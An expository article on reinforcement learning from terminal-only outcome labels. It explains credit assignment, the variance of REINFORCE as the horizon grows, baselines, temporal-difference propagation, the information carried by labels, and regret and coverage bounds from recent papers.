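# Learning from terminal-only outcome labels in reinforcement learning

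## What does a learner see when only the end of an episode is labelled?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves at a task by acting and receiving feedback. In the textbook version, the learner receives feedback after every action. In many real tasks, nobody can provide that much feedback, so the learner receives a single verdict after a long series of decisions, such as whether it won or lost, whether a patient recovered, or whether a checker accepted a proof. This verdict is a terminal-only label, or final label for short.

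*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) describes a self-driving car in training that has to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. Engineers could penalize the car for time spent outside its lane, but the same swerve may be acceptable at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person who watches the whole drive can still judge whether it stayed within acceptable bounds.

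It is hard to get a human rater to label every step of an episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) points out that the rater would have to score every situation and every move, and may refuse or take too long. It also gives a less obvious example from software design, where users who have to rate each stage of an interface lose patience and may start to rate it lower because they were asked so often. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that folds clothes. It is hard to say what one movement of the gripper is worth, but fairly easy to check whether the clothes ended up folded.

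### States, actions and returns

A *state* is the situation the learner faces at one moment, such as the car's position, its speed and the road ahead. An *action* is what the learner does in that state. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state, often with some randomness. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one run from start to end. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in an episode.

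Most of the theory assumes that each step earns a *reward*, a number that exists even if the learner never sees it. The *return* is the total reward of the episode. (Many texts shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but work on fixed-length episodes usually just adds them up.) The *value function* is the expected future return from a state if the learner keeps following its policy, and a second version also fixes the next action. Subtracting the first from the second gives the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a large family of algorithms raises or lowers the probability of each action according to its estimated advantage, so a poor estimate pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

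The running example is a toy problem in which these quantities are easy to compute. An episode consists of H choices between A and B. At each step exactly one of the two is right, and the choice has no effect on what comes next, so the only thing the learner has to discover about the environment is which choices are right. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use the same structure, a fixed chain with one state per step and two actions, to prove a lower bound on the data a learner needs.

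If each right choice earns one point, a learner that tosses a coin at every step has a value of H/2 at the start of an H-step episode, or five points when the episode has ten steps. At any step, the right choice has an advantage of half a point and the wrong one minus half a point. These advantages stay the same whether the episode has ten steps or a thousand, while the expected return grows with the number of steps.

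### Two records of the same episode

*Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, and *outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the whole episode or the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) treats them as two formats for the same data. A process-supervised record lists a state, an action and a reward for each of H steps. An outcome-supervised record lists the same states and actions, with one number at the end in place of the H rewards. Here is a four-step episode of the running example in both formats.

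| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | After the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, present in both records | A | B | B | A | |
| Feedback under process supervision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Feedback under outcome supervision | none | none | none | none | 3 |

The learner usually has a full record of the states it visited and the actions it took, and lacks only feedback on individual steps. Efroni and colleagues' model assumes that, at the end of each episode, the learner observes every state-action pair it visited and the sum of the rewards.

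The four rewards can be added up to get the label, but they can't be recovered from it. A label of 3 fits four different patterns, one for each step that might have been the mistake. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a method for long control tasks with sparse rewards, starts from the same ambiguity. When many step-by-step explanations fit one outcome, the learner has trouble telling useful behaviour from behaviour that happened to accompany success.

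The record includes the actions, so a learner can narrow down the explanations by comparing episodes. Suppose the learner repeats the episode above, changes only the second choice, and sees the label rise from 3 to 4. Then B was wrong at step 2. If the labels are exact and the learner can choose its own actions, it can solve the whole running example in H + 1 episodes: one baseline and one altered copy for each step. In practice, noise in the labels can hide a one-point difference, and a learner that works *offline*, from a fixed set of past episodes, cannot run new episodes to make the comparisons it needs.

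### Sparse, delayed and terminal-only feedback

People often use "sparse reward", "delayed reward" and "final label" interchangeably. Pignatelli and colleagues object to confusing the first two. In a task with sparse reward, the learner's actions hardly affect the outcome, except in rare instances. When reward is delayed, actions may have frequent and reliable effects that arrive late. Their standard example of delay is a task in which the learner must pick up a key early to open a door much later.

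A terminal-only label differs from a sparse or delayed reward because it describes what the learner receives, which need not reflect how the task works. Suppose a driving examiner marks every mistake as it happens but gives the candidate only the total. The underlying reward is neither sparse nor delayed, since each mistake affects the mark sheet immediately and a change to almost any manoeuvre would change the total, but the candidate still receives only one number. Conversely, a robot that finds a single coin halfway through a maze has a sparse reward but receives it immediately.

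A *bandit problem* has a single decision followed by feedback, so its horizon is one and the final label does not have to be divided among steps. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes reinforcement learning as an extension of the contextual bandit (a bandit in which the learner sees some information before it chooses) to decisions with long-term consequences. Treating each complete sequence of actions as one option turns a long episode into a bandit problem, but the running example would then have 2ᴴ options, which is over a million at twenty steps. A plain bandit algorithm would also learn nothing about one sequence from a good result for another, even if the two shared nineteen of their twenty choices.

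### Kinds of label and the rules behind them

Final labels can be scalar or binary, among other forms. A *scalar* label is a number, such as a score. Ren and Xie require only that its average for a given episode equal the return, so a single label may differ from the return. A *binary* label records success or failure. Chatterji and colleagues model the probability of success as a logistic function of a weighted sum of features of the whole episode. They do not assume that each step has its own reward, so the best policy may need to depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas ordinarily the current state would be enough.

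With a *pairwise preference*, a judge compares two episodes and picks the better one. The usual model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives the probability that the judge prefers an episode with return R₁ to one with return R₂ as

exp(γR₁) / (exp(γR₁) + exp(γR₂)),

where γ sets how reliably the judge notices a difference. Preferences reveal only differences in return. If every episode were worth ten points more, every preference would stay the same, though Ren and Xie note that this does no harm when the aim is to choose a policy.

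Binary labels and preferences each provide information that the other does not, so binary labels are not clearly the weaker form of feedback, although Chatterji and colleagues call them that. A preference can rank one successful episode above another, while success labels mark both the same. Binary labels can show that both episodes in a pair failed, which a preference between the two cannot show.

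An *aggregation rule* combines the per-step results into the labelled outcome. The table applies three such rules to three five-step episodes, with 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one.

| Step results | Sum | Threshold on the sum (at most one bad step) | Every step must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | accept | success |
| 1 1 0 1 1 | 4 | accept | failure |
| 0 1 0 0 1 | 2 | reject | failure |

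When the outcome is the sum of the step results, every step changes it. A threshold hides most of those changes, so the learner cannot tell a perfect episode from one that only just passed. Low and colleagues use a threshold for safety, where each step has a hidden cost and the episode is labelled "acceptable" as long as the total stays below a hidden tolerance. When every step must succeed, the outcome is the product of the step results, so one zero makes it zero. This is equivalent to the threshold rule with no tolerance.

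The form of a label does not determine the rule that produced it. A pass-or-fail label may come from a threshold, from the requirement that every step succeed, or even from a sum, if the probability of a pass is proportional to the return. The rule greatly affects how much data a learner needs, because requiring every step to succeed can make the number of episodes grow exponentially with the horizon. The problem becomes somewhat easier if the labeller also gives *checkpoint labels*, which are judgements of the part of the episode completed so far.

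Safety researchers usually state limits on behaviour as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The learner must maximise its expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a budget.

### Credit assignment and exploration

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each action contributed to the outcome. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) describes the problem under that name. A game of chess or checkers has a definite result but involves a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were nearly independent, and that machines built on that assumption were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He also quoted Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programs, who doubted that a win, loss or draw held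 enough information for a machine to learn from in any practical time.

Minsky's example of failure was a program by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, ran each one, and used its success or failure to reinforce individual instructions. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed much of the trouble to credit assignment, because a program succeeds when groups of instructions work together, and rewarding instructions one at a time ignores this. Newell's doubt about games turned out to be too strong, at least with modern computing power. Osband and colleagues could cite a system that had mastered Go purely by playing against itself.

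*Exploration*, or finding behaviour worth learning from, is a separate problem from connecting a result with the action that caused it. Osband and colleagues built small tests that separate the two. In their "umbrella" test, only the first decision matters, and up to 100 steps of irrelevant events follow it. Exploration is easy here. In the two-action version that Pignatelli and colleagues draw, a learner acting at random makes the right first move half the time, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. The hard part is connecting the result with a move made so long before. Many algorithms give more credit to recent actions, which in this task have no effect on the result.

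The "deep sea" test is hard for the opposite reason. The learner starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the learner gets a bonus of 1 only if it moves right at every step. Random play achieves that once in 2ᴺ episodes, or about one in a million when N is 20. Feedback after every step doesn't help, because the small penalties steer the learner away from the bonus. Once an episode has succeeded, however, the learner can repeat the same moves without knowing which of them mattered.

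Algorithms that assign credit well don't necessarily explore well. A deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that learns a value function, did quite well on the credit-assignment tests and extremely poorly on the exploration tests. Osband and colleagues also tested a variant that uses an estimate of its own uncertainty to guide exploration. It did far better than the original on the exploration tests and performed much like it on the others.

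Outside such purpose-built tests, the two are hard to tell apart. Pignatelli and colleagues propose a rough diagnosis: if the data already contain enough successful episodes and the learner still fails, the problem is credit assignment. They say it is an open question how many successes are enough. In the running example, the aggregation rule determines which problem the learner faces. If right choices add up, random play makes the right choice at any given step in half of all episodes, and the remaining problem is credit assignment. If every step must succeed, the example becomes the deep sea without its small penalties. Random play then succeeds once in 2ᴴ episodes, and the learner receives the same label every time until it does.

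## Why does one final label say less about each step as episodes get longer?

A learner with only a final label has to judge every action in an episode by the same number. One action may account for a tenth of the combined effect on that number in a ten-step episode, but only a thousandth in a thousand-step episode, where the effects of the other 999 actions make its own effect harder to detect. This problem is easiest to quantify for REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm that can learn from final labels.

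### One return in every update

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is a *policy gradient* method. Such methods adjust the policy's parameters, written θ, in the direction that most increases the expected return J(θ). The expected return is a sum over all possible episodes of the episode's probability times its return R, and only the probabilities depend on θ. Because the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of the expected return is an average that the learner can estimate by sampling episodes:

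∇J(θ) = E[R × ∇ log p(episode)].

An episode's probability is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. That leaves

∇J(θ) = E[R × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H)],

where uₜ, the *score* of step t, is the gradient of the log-probability of the action that the policy took at that step.

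The learner needs no model of the environment, even though changing θ also changes which states it visits, a point that the course notes in Stanford's *Policy Gradients* stress. It doesn't need individual rewards either. Efroni and colleagues write the same gradient with nothing but the total, so REINFORCE runs on final labels as it stands. (They add that it can need exponentially many episodes when exploration is hard.)

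In this formula, the same R multiplies every score. With per-step rewards, the learner could improve each action's update by leaving out rewards earned before that action, since an action cannot affect the past. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, replacing R with the "reward-to-go" from each step. When the only reward arrives after the last action, there are no earlier rewards to leave out, so the reward-to-go from every step is the full return.

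In the four-step episode from the previous section, the learner chose A, B, B, A and received a label of 3. Suppose the policy has one parameter per step, which sets the probability of choosing A. While the policy is equally likely to choose A or B, the score is +½ after an A and −½ after a B. The update therefore moves each parameter by 1.5 towards the choice the learner made, even at the one step where that choice was wrong. The estimate is still correct on average, because the right choice at any step tends to come with a slightly higher label. But the learner needs enough episodes for that slight difference to show.

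### What a baseline removes and what it leaves

When all returns are positive, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every action it tries, and good actions gain only because they are pushed up more. The usual remedy is to subtract a number b, called a *baseline*, from the return, so that an episode with a return below b lowers the probability of its actions. Subtracting b does not bias the gradient estimate as long as b does not depend on the action whose update it enters. The probabilities of all available actions always add up to 1, so the score (the gradient of the chosen action's log probability) averages zero over the policy's choices, and so does b times the score.

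To see what this buys, suppose that each right choice in the running example adds D to the return, that every step also adds random noise with variance s², and that the learner still tosses a coin at each step. To judge one step, it compares the average label after A with the average label after B. The true difference between the two is D. The labels also vary because of the other H − 1 coin tosses, which contribute a variance of D²/4 each, and because of the H noise terms. Over n episodes, the standard error of the comparison is the square root of 4/n times that total variance. It shrinks to the size of D when

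n = (H − 1) + 4Hs²/D², or about H(1 + 4s²/D²).

With a separate reward for each step, only that step's noise matters, so n is 4s²/D² regardless of the horizon. The table uses D = 0.5 and s = 1, and also lists n for plain REINFORCE without a baseline.

| Horizon | Final label, no baseline | Final label, average return subtracted | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 270 | about 170 | 16 |
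| 100 | about 11,700 | about 1,700 | 16 |
| 1,000 | about 1,017,000 | about 17,000 | 16 |

The average return grows in proportion to the episode length H, and the variance includes the square of that average, which grows with H². A baseline removes this term, which reduces the variance modestly at ten steps and sixtyfold at a thousand. The randomness from the other steps remains, and its variance grows with H.

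A learner that stopped at one standard error would still prefer the wrong action at about 16% of steps, or 160 in a thousand, and halving the standard error would take four times as many episodes. However, the learner can use the same 17,000 episodes for all thousand steps. The previous section's method of changing one choice at a time needed only H + 1 episodes with exact labels, but with this much noise it would need about 16,000 episodes to test a single step.

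Longer episodes also make each update less reliable. If the noise follows a bell curve, a right choice receives negative credit in about 40% of episodes when each step has its own reward. With a final label and a baseline, that figure is 47% at ten steps and 49.7% at a thousand, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Better baselines can reduce the remaining noise, although every update still contains the same final return. A value function can predict the return from the current state, and so subtract good or bad luck that had already happened by that step. (This would not help in the running example, where the state shows nothing about earlier luck.) Li and colleagues found another weakness in the average-return baseline when training language models, where each action is a *token* (a word or piece of a word). The sum of the scores grows like a random walk as a response gets longer, and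 some responses end up with much larger sums than others. The responses with larger sums contribute most of the variance, but a plain average gives them no extra weight. Their method instead weights each response by its accumulated squared scores, separately at each token. With four responses per question, it matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens.

### How fast the noise grows

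The linear growth in the table depends on the type of reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the variance of the REINFORCE estimate for two cases. In both, scores at different steps are uncorrelated, so the squared length of their sum grows at most in proportion to H. If the return always lies between 0 and 1, as with a pass-or-fail label, the variance limit also grows in proportion to H. If rewards accumulate over the episode, the return can grow in proportion to H, so its square contributes a factor of H² and the limit grows in proportion to H³.

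Treating a language model's whole response as one action gives the same gradient estimate, with the same noise, as treating each token as an action. The probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, so its score (the gradient of its log-probability) is the sum of the token scores. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) withdrew his earlier claim that variance growing quadratically with length makes training over many steps noisier than treating the response as one step.

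A pass-or-fail label scored 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so its variance cannot grow exponentially with the horizon, although *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of the final return after a given action can. The signal, however, can shrink exponentially. If every step must succeed, the choice at one step affects the outcome only when all the other steps go right, and *h1* (2025) derives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to the probability that the whole episode succeeds. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) correctly warns that there is no universal multiplier based on horizon alone, because the baseline, the correlations between scores and the mix of episodes also matter.

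Wei and colleagues also measured the noise directly in two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a jointed body run. They replaced the usual per-step rewards with their rescaled total, revealed only at the end of the episode. Their measure, the *noise scale*, is the variance of the estimate from one episode divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In the running example, it equals the number of episodes in the table. When the horizon rose 40-fold, from 5 to 200 steps, the noise scale rose about 41-fold in Pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032), close to the linear growth in the simple calculation. The task also mattered, since HalfCheetah was 4 to 11 times noisier than Pendulum at the same horizon.

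Evolution strategies avoid the sum of scores by randomising the policy's parameters instead of its actions. They make random changes to the parameters once per episode and keep the directions that lead to higher returns. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which applies this to language models, points out that its estimate contains no sum over steps and so avoids one source of noise that grows with H. It doesn't claim to remove every difficulty of long episodes, because final returns may still become rarer or harder to tell apart.

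### Carrying a reward backwards

Value functions offer a different use of the final label. In *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, the learner updates its estimate for each state using its estimate for the next one, a practice known as bootstrapping:

V(state) ← V(state) + a × [reward + V(next state) − V(state)],

where a is the learning rate. Consider a chain of H states with a reward of 1 at the end and all estimates at zero. After one episode, only the last state's value has changed, to a. After two, the state before it has a value of a². The reward moves back through the chain as a wave, advancing about one state every 1/a episodes, so it needs about H/a episodes to reach the first state. For H = 100 and a = 0.1 that is about 1,000 episodes. The first state has about 1% of its correct value after 800 episodes, half after 1,000 and 98% after 1,200.

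This delay occurs even though nothing in the chain is random. Setting a to 1 would cut the delay to 100 episodes, but in a noisy task each estimate would then equal the latest outcome.

A *Monte Carlo* method updates each state directly towards the return that followed. The final reward affects the first state's value in the first episode, and that value is half correct after seven episodes. However, every update includes the randomness of all the remaining steps, as in REINFORCE. *Multi-step* methods are a compromise between the two. They add up n actual rewards and then use the estimate for the state n steps ahead, so the final reward's effect moves back n states at a time. With n = 10, the chain above needs about 100 episodes.

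Bootstrapping can also let errors build up on the way back from the end when a neural network stores the values, because each estimate is learned from another estimate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a "combination lock", a chain in which one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. The learner loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, so the rewards don't show which action is right. The data covered the whole chain, so exploration was not the difficulty. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, a deep Q-network with one-step updates deteriorated faster than one with 64-step updates. Both fitted their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and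 lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues then tried simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of four standard offline methods solved all four tasks. Switching one method from one-step to multi-step updates, with the same network size, improved its results substantially on many tasks. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, success stayed at zero until they also split the policy into one part that chose intermediate goals and another that pursued them. Slow or inaccurate value learning was therefore only part of the problem. Multi-step updates also assume that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches, because they credit a state with whatever the policy that produced the recordings did next.

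Many current methods blend all these options. Generalized advantage estimation averages the one-step, two-step and longer estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. A fixed λ that suits short episodes can nearly eliminate the final label's influence in long ones. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 steps, the outcome has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻²³ in the estimate for the first action, so that estimate depends almost entirely on learned values. Wei and colleagues adjusted λ to the horizon so that the outcome kept a minimum weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51, depending on the setting.

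Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that reducing noise with a learned value function, or *critic*, helps more in longer episodes. They compared Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a critic, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses only the average return of several episodes from the same start. In Pendulum, with the heaviest bootstrapping, GRPO overtook PPO once each update used 4 episodes at a horizon of 5, 256 at a horizon of 25, and 65,536 at a horizon of 200. More episodes average out GRPO's noise, but they can't correct the bias of an inaccurate critic. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, however, because the critic in these control tasks received the reward earned so far as an input, which a learner with only a final label would not have.

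### What discounting does to a late reward

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%.

When rewards arrive throughout an episode, discounting can reduce noise by shrinking the contribution of distant, mostly unrelated rewards. When the only reward comes at the end, discounting shrinks the only learning signal. The last action gets full credit and the first gets almost none, which suits tasks like Osband and colleagues' umbrella test poorly, because only the first decision matters there. If episodes have a fixed length, discounting doesn't change the ranking of first actions in principle, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and a thousand steps, any error in the learned values larger than 0.00004 can reverse it. If the task also offers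 an immediate reward of 0.001, the discounted learner should prefer that to a reward of 1 after a thousand steps.

With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and a factor of 1 is possible when every episode ends. With either factor, long returns are still noisy and one-step learning still spreads values slowly.

### How many bits a label can carry

Information theory puts numbers on Newell's doubt that a win, loss or draw held enough information to learn from. A binary label that is positive with probability p carries on average

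−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A success-or-failure label provides at most one bit of information per episode, when the two outcomes are equally likely. It provides 0.47 bits when success has probability 0.1 and about 0.08 bits when success has probability 0.01, because the learner can already predict most of the labels. To completely solve a thousand-step task with two choices at each step, a learner needs a thousand bits. At 0.08 bits per episode, any algorithm would need more than 12,000 episodes, even with noise-free labels.

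A numerical score carries more information than a pass/fail label, but the information per step still falls as episodes get longer. Under random play, an exact count of right choices carries about 2.7 bits in a ten-step episode and 6 bits in a thousand-step episode, or about 0.27 and 0.006 bits per step.

John Schulman applies this reasoning to language models in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines. Supervised training gives a model feedback on every token, so the information grows with the length of the text. In a policy gradient method, the only part of the update that depends on the unknown reward is the advantage, a single number per episode. If that number can take B distinguishable values, the update from one episode can carry at most log₂ B bits about the reward, whatever the model's size. For episodes of thousands of tokens, Schulman estimates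 that a model absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised learning.

The report's experiments fit this estimate. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. One run made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest LoRA had three million trainable weights and did as well as training the whole model. This result does not measure the information in a label, because those weights could have held almost 19 bits per attempt, assuming the capacity of two bits per weight that the report cites from earlier work.

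This limit applies only to information about the reward that passes through a policy gradient update. States and transitions also carry information. A robot that fails to find the exit of a maze receives one uninformative label, but its path shows which corridors are dead ends, and a learner that builds a map can use this next time. Thinking Machines likewise says that algorithms that learn to predict their observations could extract far more from each episode.

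A few bits can also be enough. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why training on final labels works well for language models even though a single success-or-failure bit may follow hundreds of thousands of tokens. Part of the answer is that the number of bits needed depends on what the learner already knows. A learner needs a thousand bits to settle a thousand independent binary choices, but only one to choose between two complete strategies it already knows.

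### Measured costs of training

Longer episodes require more computation because more of them are needed and each one has more steps. In the running example, 170 episodes of ten steps come to 1,700 decisions, while 17,000 episodes of a thousand steps come to 17 million. In language models, the computation per token also rises with length, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) estimates that the computation needed to generate a long response grows with the square of its length.

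*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much more training a language model needed as proofs got deeper. In each generated logic puzzle, the model had to pick the one conclusion that followed from a set of facts, and it was rewarded only for its final answer. The researchers could change the depth of the required proof without changing the puzzle's format. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of depth. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve in every case. For simple if-then rules the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. For the richest logic it was 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplied the training by about six.

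The exponent also depended on the choice of training problems. For puzzles with "and" rules, the exponent was 1.33 when depth increased gradually during training, 1.70 with a mixture of depths, and 2.36 with only the deepest problems. Each question had four possible answers, so a random guess was right a quarter of the time at any depth. Training therefore never produced the long run of identical failures that makes an "every step must succeed" task so hard, and the moderate growth may not carry over to tasks where guessing almost never works.

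In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and compared repeated occurrences of the same action in the same state. At the peak, over 40% of these actions received positive credit in some episodes and negative credit in others, and less than 20% of the gradient remained after the opposing updates cancelled. Some disagreement is normal, as the running example shows, and averaging can remove it. The small remaining share indicates how much averaging the learner needed. The trained model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks with an optimal solution of at most four steps, and 53.5% of tasks with an optimal solution of more than seven. The longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to credit assignment.

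Allowing longer episodes can still help. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a limit of 50 interactions helped models trained with GRPO on AppWorld, where a task can involve several apps and needs many steps. The same limit made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions.

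## How much more data does a final label cost when rewards add up?

When the label is the sum of hidden step rewards, the extra data a learner needs grows as a low power of the horizon H, not exponentially. The learner can see which states and actions each episode contained, so each label gives one linear equation in the unknown rewards. With enough different episodes, the learner can solve for those rewards.

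### Solving for the step rewards

Suppose a task has three state-action pairs, x, y and z, and each episode visits two of them.

| Pairs visited | Label |
|---|---|
| x and y | 1.1 |
| y and z | 0.7 |
| x and z | 0.8 |

The three labels add up to 2.6, and each reward appears in two of them, so the three rewards total 1.3. Subtracting each label from that total gives z = 0.2, x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, although no label gave any of these rewards on its own.

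When rewards are noisy, this indirect method needs more data than per-step feedback. The estimate of x, (1.1 + 0.8 − 0.7)/2, combines six rewards. If each reward has independent noise with variance s², the estimate has a variance of 1.5s². With per-step feedback, the learner would average two direct observations of x, giving a variance of 0.5s². Learning from final labels therefore takes three times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

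With more episodes than unknowns, noisy equations contradict one another. *Least squares* chooses the rewards that minimise the total squared difference between the labels and the predicted sums. Efroni and colleagues put the visit counts in a matrix D, with one row per episode and one column per state-action pair, and the labels in a list V. Their estimate is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures a single answer even when the equations allow many.

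The equations have many solutions if x and y always occur in the same episodes. The labels then determine only the sum of the two rewards, so 1.0 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.6 and 0.5. This does no harm if the environment makes x and y always occur together, for example because picking up a key always leads into a corridor with one exit. Every policy then collects both rewards or neither.

It does matter if the pairs occur together only because of how the recorded policy behaved. In a two-step version of the running example, the recordings might contain only AA and BB, all labelled 1. These labels fit perfectly whether A is right at step 1 and B at step 2, so that AB would earn 2, or the reverse is true and AB would earn 0. A learner limited to these recordings therefore cannot tell whether AB is the best sequence or the worst.

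### Learning while choosing the episodes

A learner that chooses its own actions can look for the episodes it lacks. Efroni and colleagues show that, if the learner knows how actions change the state, its task is a *linear bandit*, where each option is a known list of numbers and its expected payoff is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Here the options are policies, the numbers are the expected visits to each state-action pair, and the weights are the rewards. Even if there are exponentially many policies, the learner has only one unknown reward per state-action pair to estimate. The running example has 2ᴴ sequences but only 2H unknowns, so a good result for one sequence also provides information about others.

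Efroni and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes. The table gives their upper bounds on regret for S states, A actions and step rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last row also assumes that SA is at least H.

| Dynamics | How the learner explores | Regret | Computation per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
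| Known | Picks the policy with the highest plausible value | SAH√K | Intractable in general |
| Known | Adds random noise to its reward estimates, then plans | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | One planning problem |
| Unknown | Does the same, with a bonus for rarely tried actions | S²A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K | One planning problem |

When regret is proportional to √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. In the first row, it falls below ε after about (SAH/ε)² episodes. The best possible regret with per-step rewards is about H√(SAK), smaller than the first row by a factor of √(SA). The table contains only upper limits, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether better algorithms could lower them, so this comparison doesn't prove that final labels must increase regret by that factor.

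The least-squares estimate also works when the dynamics are unknown. The learner then cannot calculate a policy's expected visits, but it can count the visits in each finished episode. Because the estimate uses these counts, errors in the learner's model of the environment don't distort the reward estimates.

Chatterji and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for success-or-failure labels under their logistic model, in which a weighted sum of episode features (the score) determines the probability of success. They assume that the learner knows the d features but not the weights, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that the feature vector has length at most 1, and that the weight vector has length at most a known B. Their algorithm fits the weights by logistic regression and adds bonuses for unfamiliar episodes and poorly known transitions. It then follows the policy that looks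 best with those bonuses. Apart from logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with the number of episodes N, its regret is at most of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] √N.

The quantity κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get. When episodes almost always or almost never succeed, a higher score barely changes the success rate, so the labels contain little information about the weights. At even odds, κ is 4, but it rises to about 150 if scores can reach 5 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

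The bound is therefore polynomial in the horizon only if B stays fixed as episodes get longer. If each right choice adds a fixed amount to the score, B must grow in proportion to H, and κ can then grow exponentially.

Finding the best-looking policy may also be computationally hard, because the right action can depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version under two more assumptions. First, the features must be sums of per-step features, and features from different steps must be orthogonal. Second, some policy must be able to explore each direction in feature space. This version's regret grows slightly faster with N.

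### Coverage of steps and of whole episodes

How well an offline learner can do depends on what the recordings contain. Theorists measure this by comparing a target policy, usually the best one, with the policy that produced the data. For each step, state and action, they take the probability that the target policy is in that state and takes that action, and divide it by the same probability for the data policy. The largest ratio is the coefficient of state-action coverage, C. The coefficient of trajectory coverage is the largest such ratio for complete episodes. A smaller value of either coefficient means better data.

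Suppose the data in the running example came from a policy that tosses a coin at every step. The best policy makes the right choice at each step with probability 1 and the data policy does so with probability ½, so the state-action coefficient C is 2 for any horizon H. But the best policy gets every step right in every episode, while the data policy does so with probability 1/2ᴴ, so the trajectory coefficient is 2ᴴ. C can be this much smaller because it pools all the episodes that pass through a given state and action.

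It was not obvious that state-action coverage would be enough for learning from final labels. Least squares makes the predicted totals accurate for episodes like the recorded ones, but the learner needs accurate totals for episodes from a different policy. The simplest way to transfer the guarantee to those episodes multiplies the squared error by the trajectory coefficient.

Jia and colleagues proved that the learner can avoid this exponential factor. Suppose the returns lie between 0 and 1, and the learner fits its rewards by least squares from a finite set of candidates that includes the true one. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most a constant times

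H^(3/2) √(C log(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of candidates, n is the number of episodes, and C is the coefficient for the policy in question. Reducing the error to ε takes about H³C log(M)/ε² episodes, so doubling the horizon at constant coverage requires about eight times as much data.

The theorem lets a learner reuse methods designed for per-step rewards. The learner fits a reward model on half of the episodes, uses it to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. In this simple version, the data must cover every policy the algorithm might return. A more cautious version, which fits a separate reward model for each policy, needs good coverage only of the best policy.

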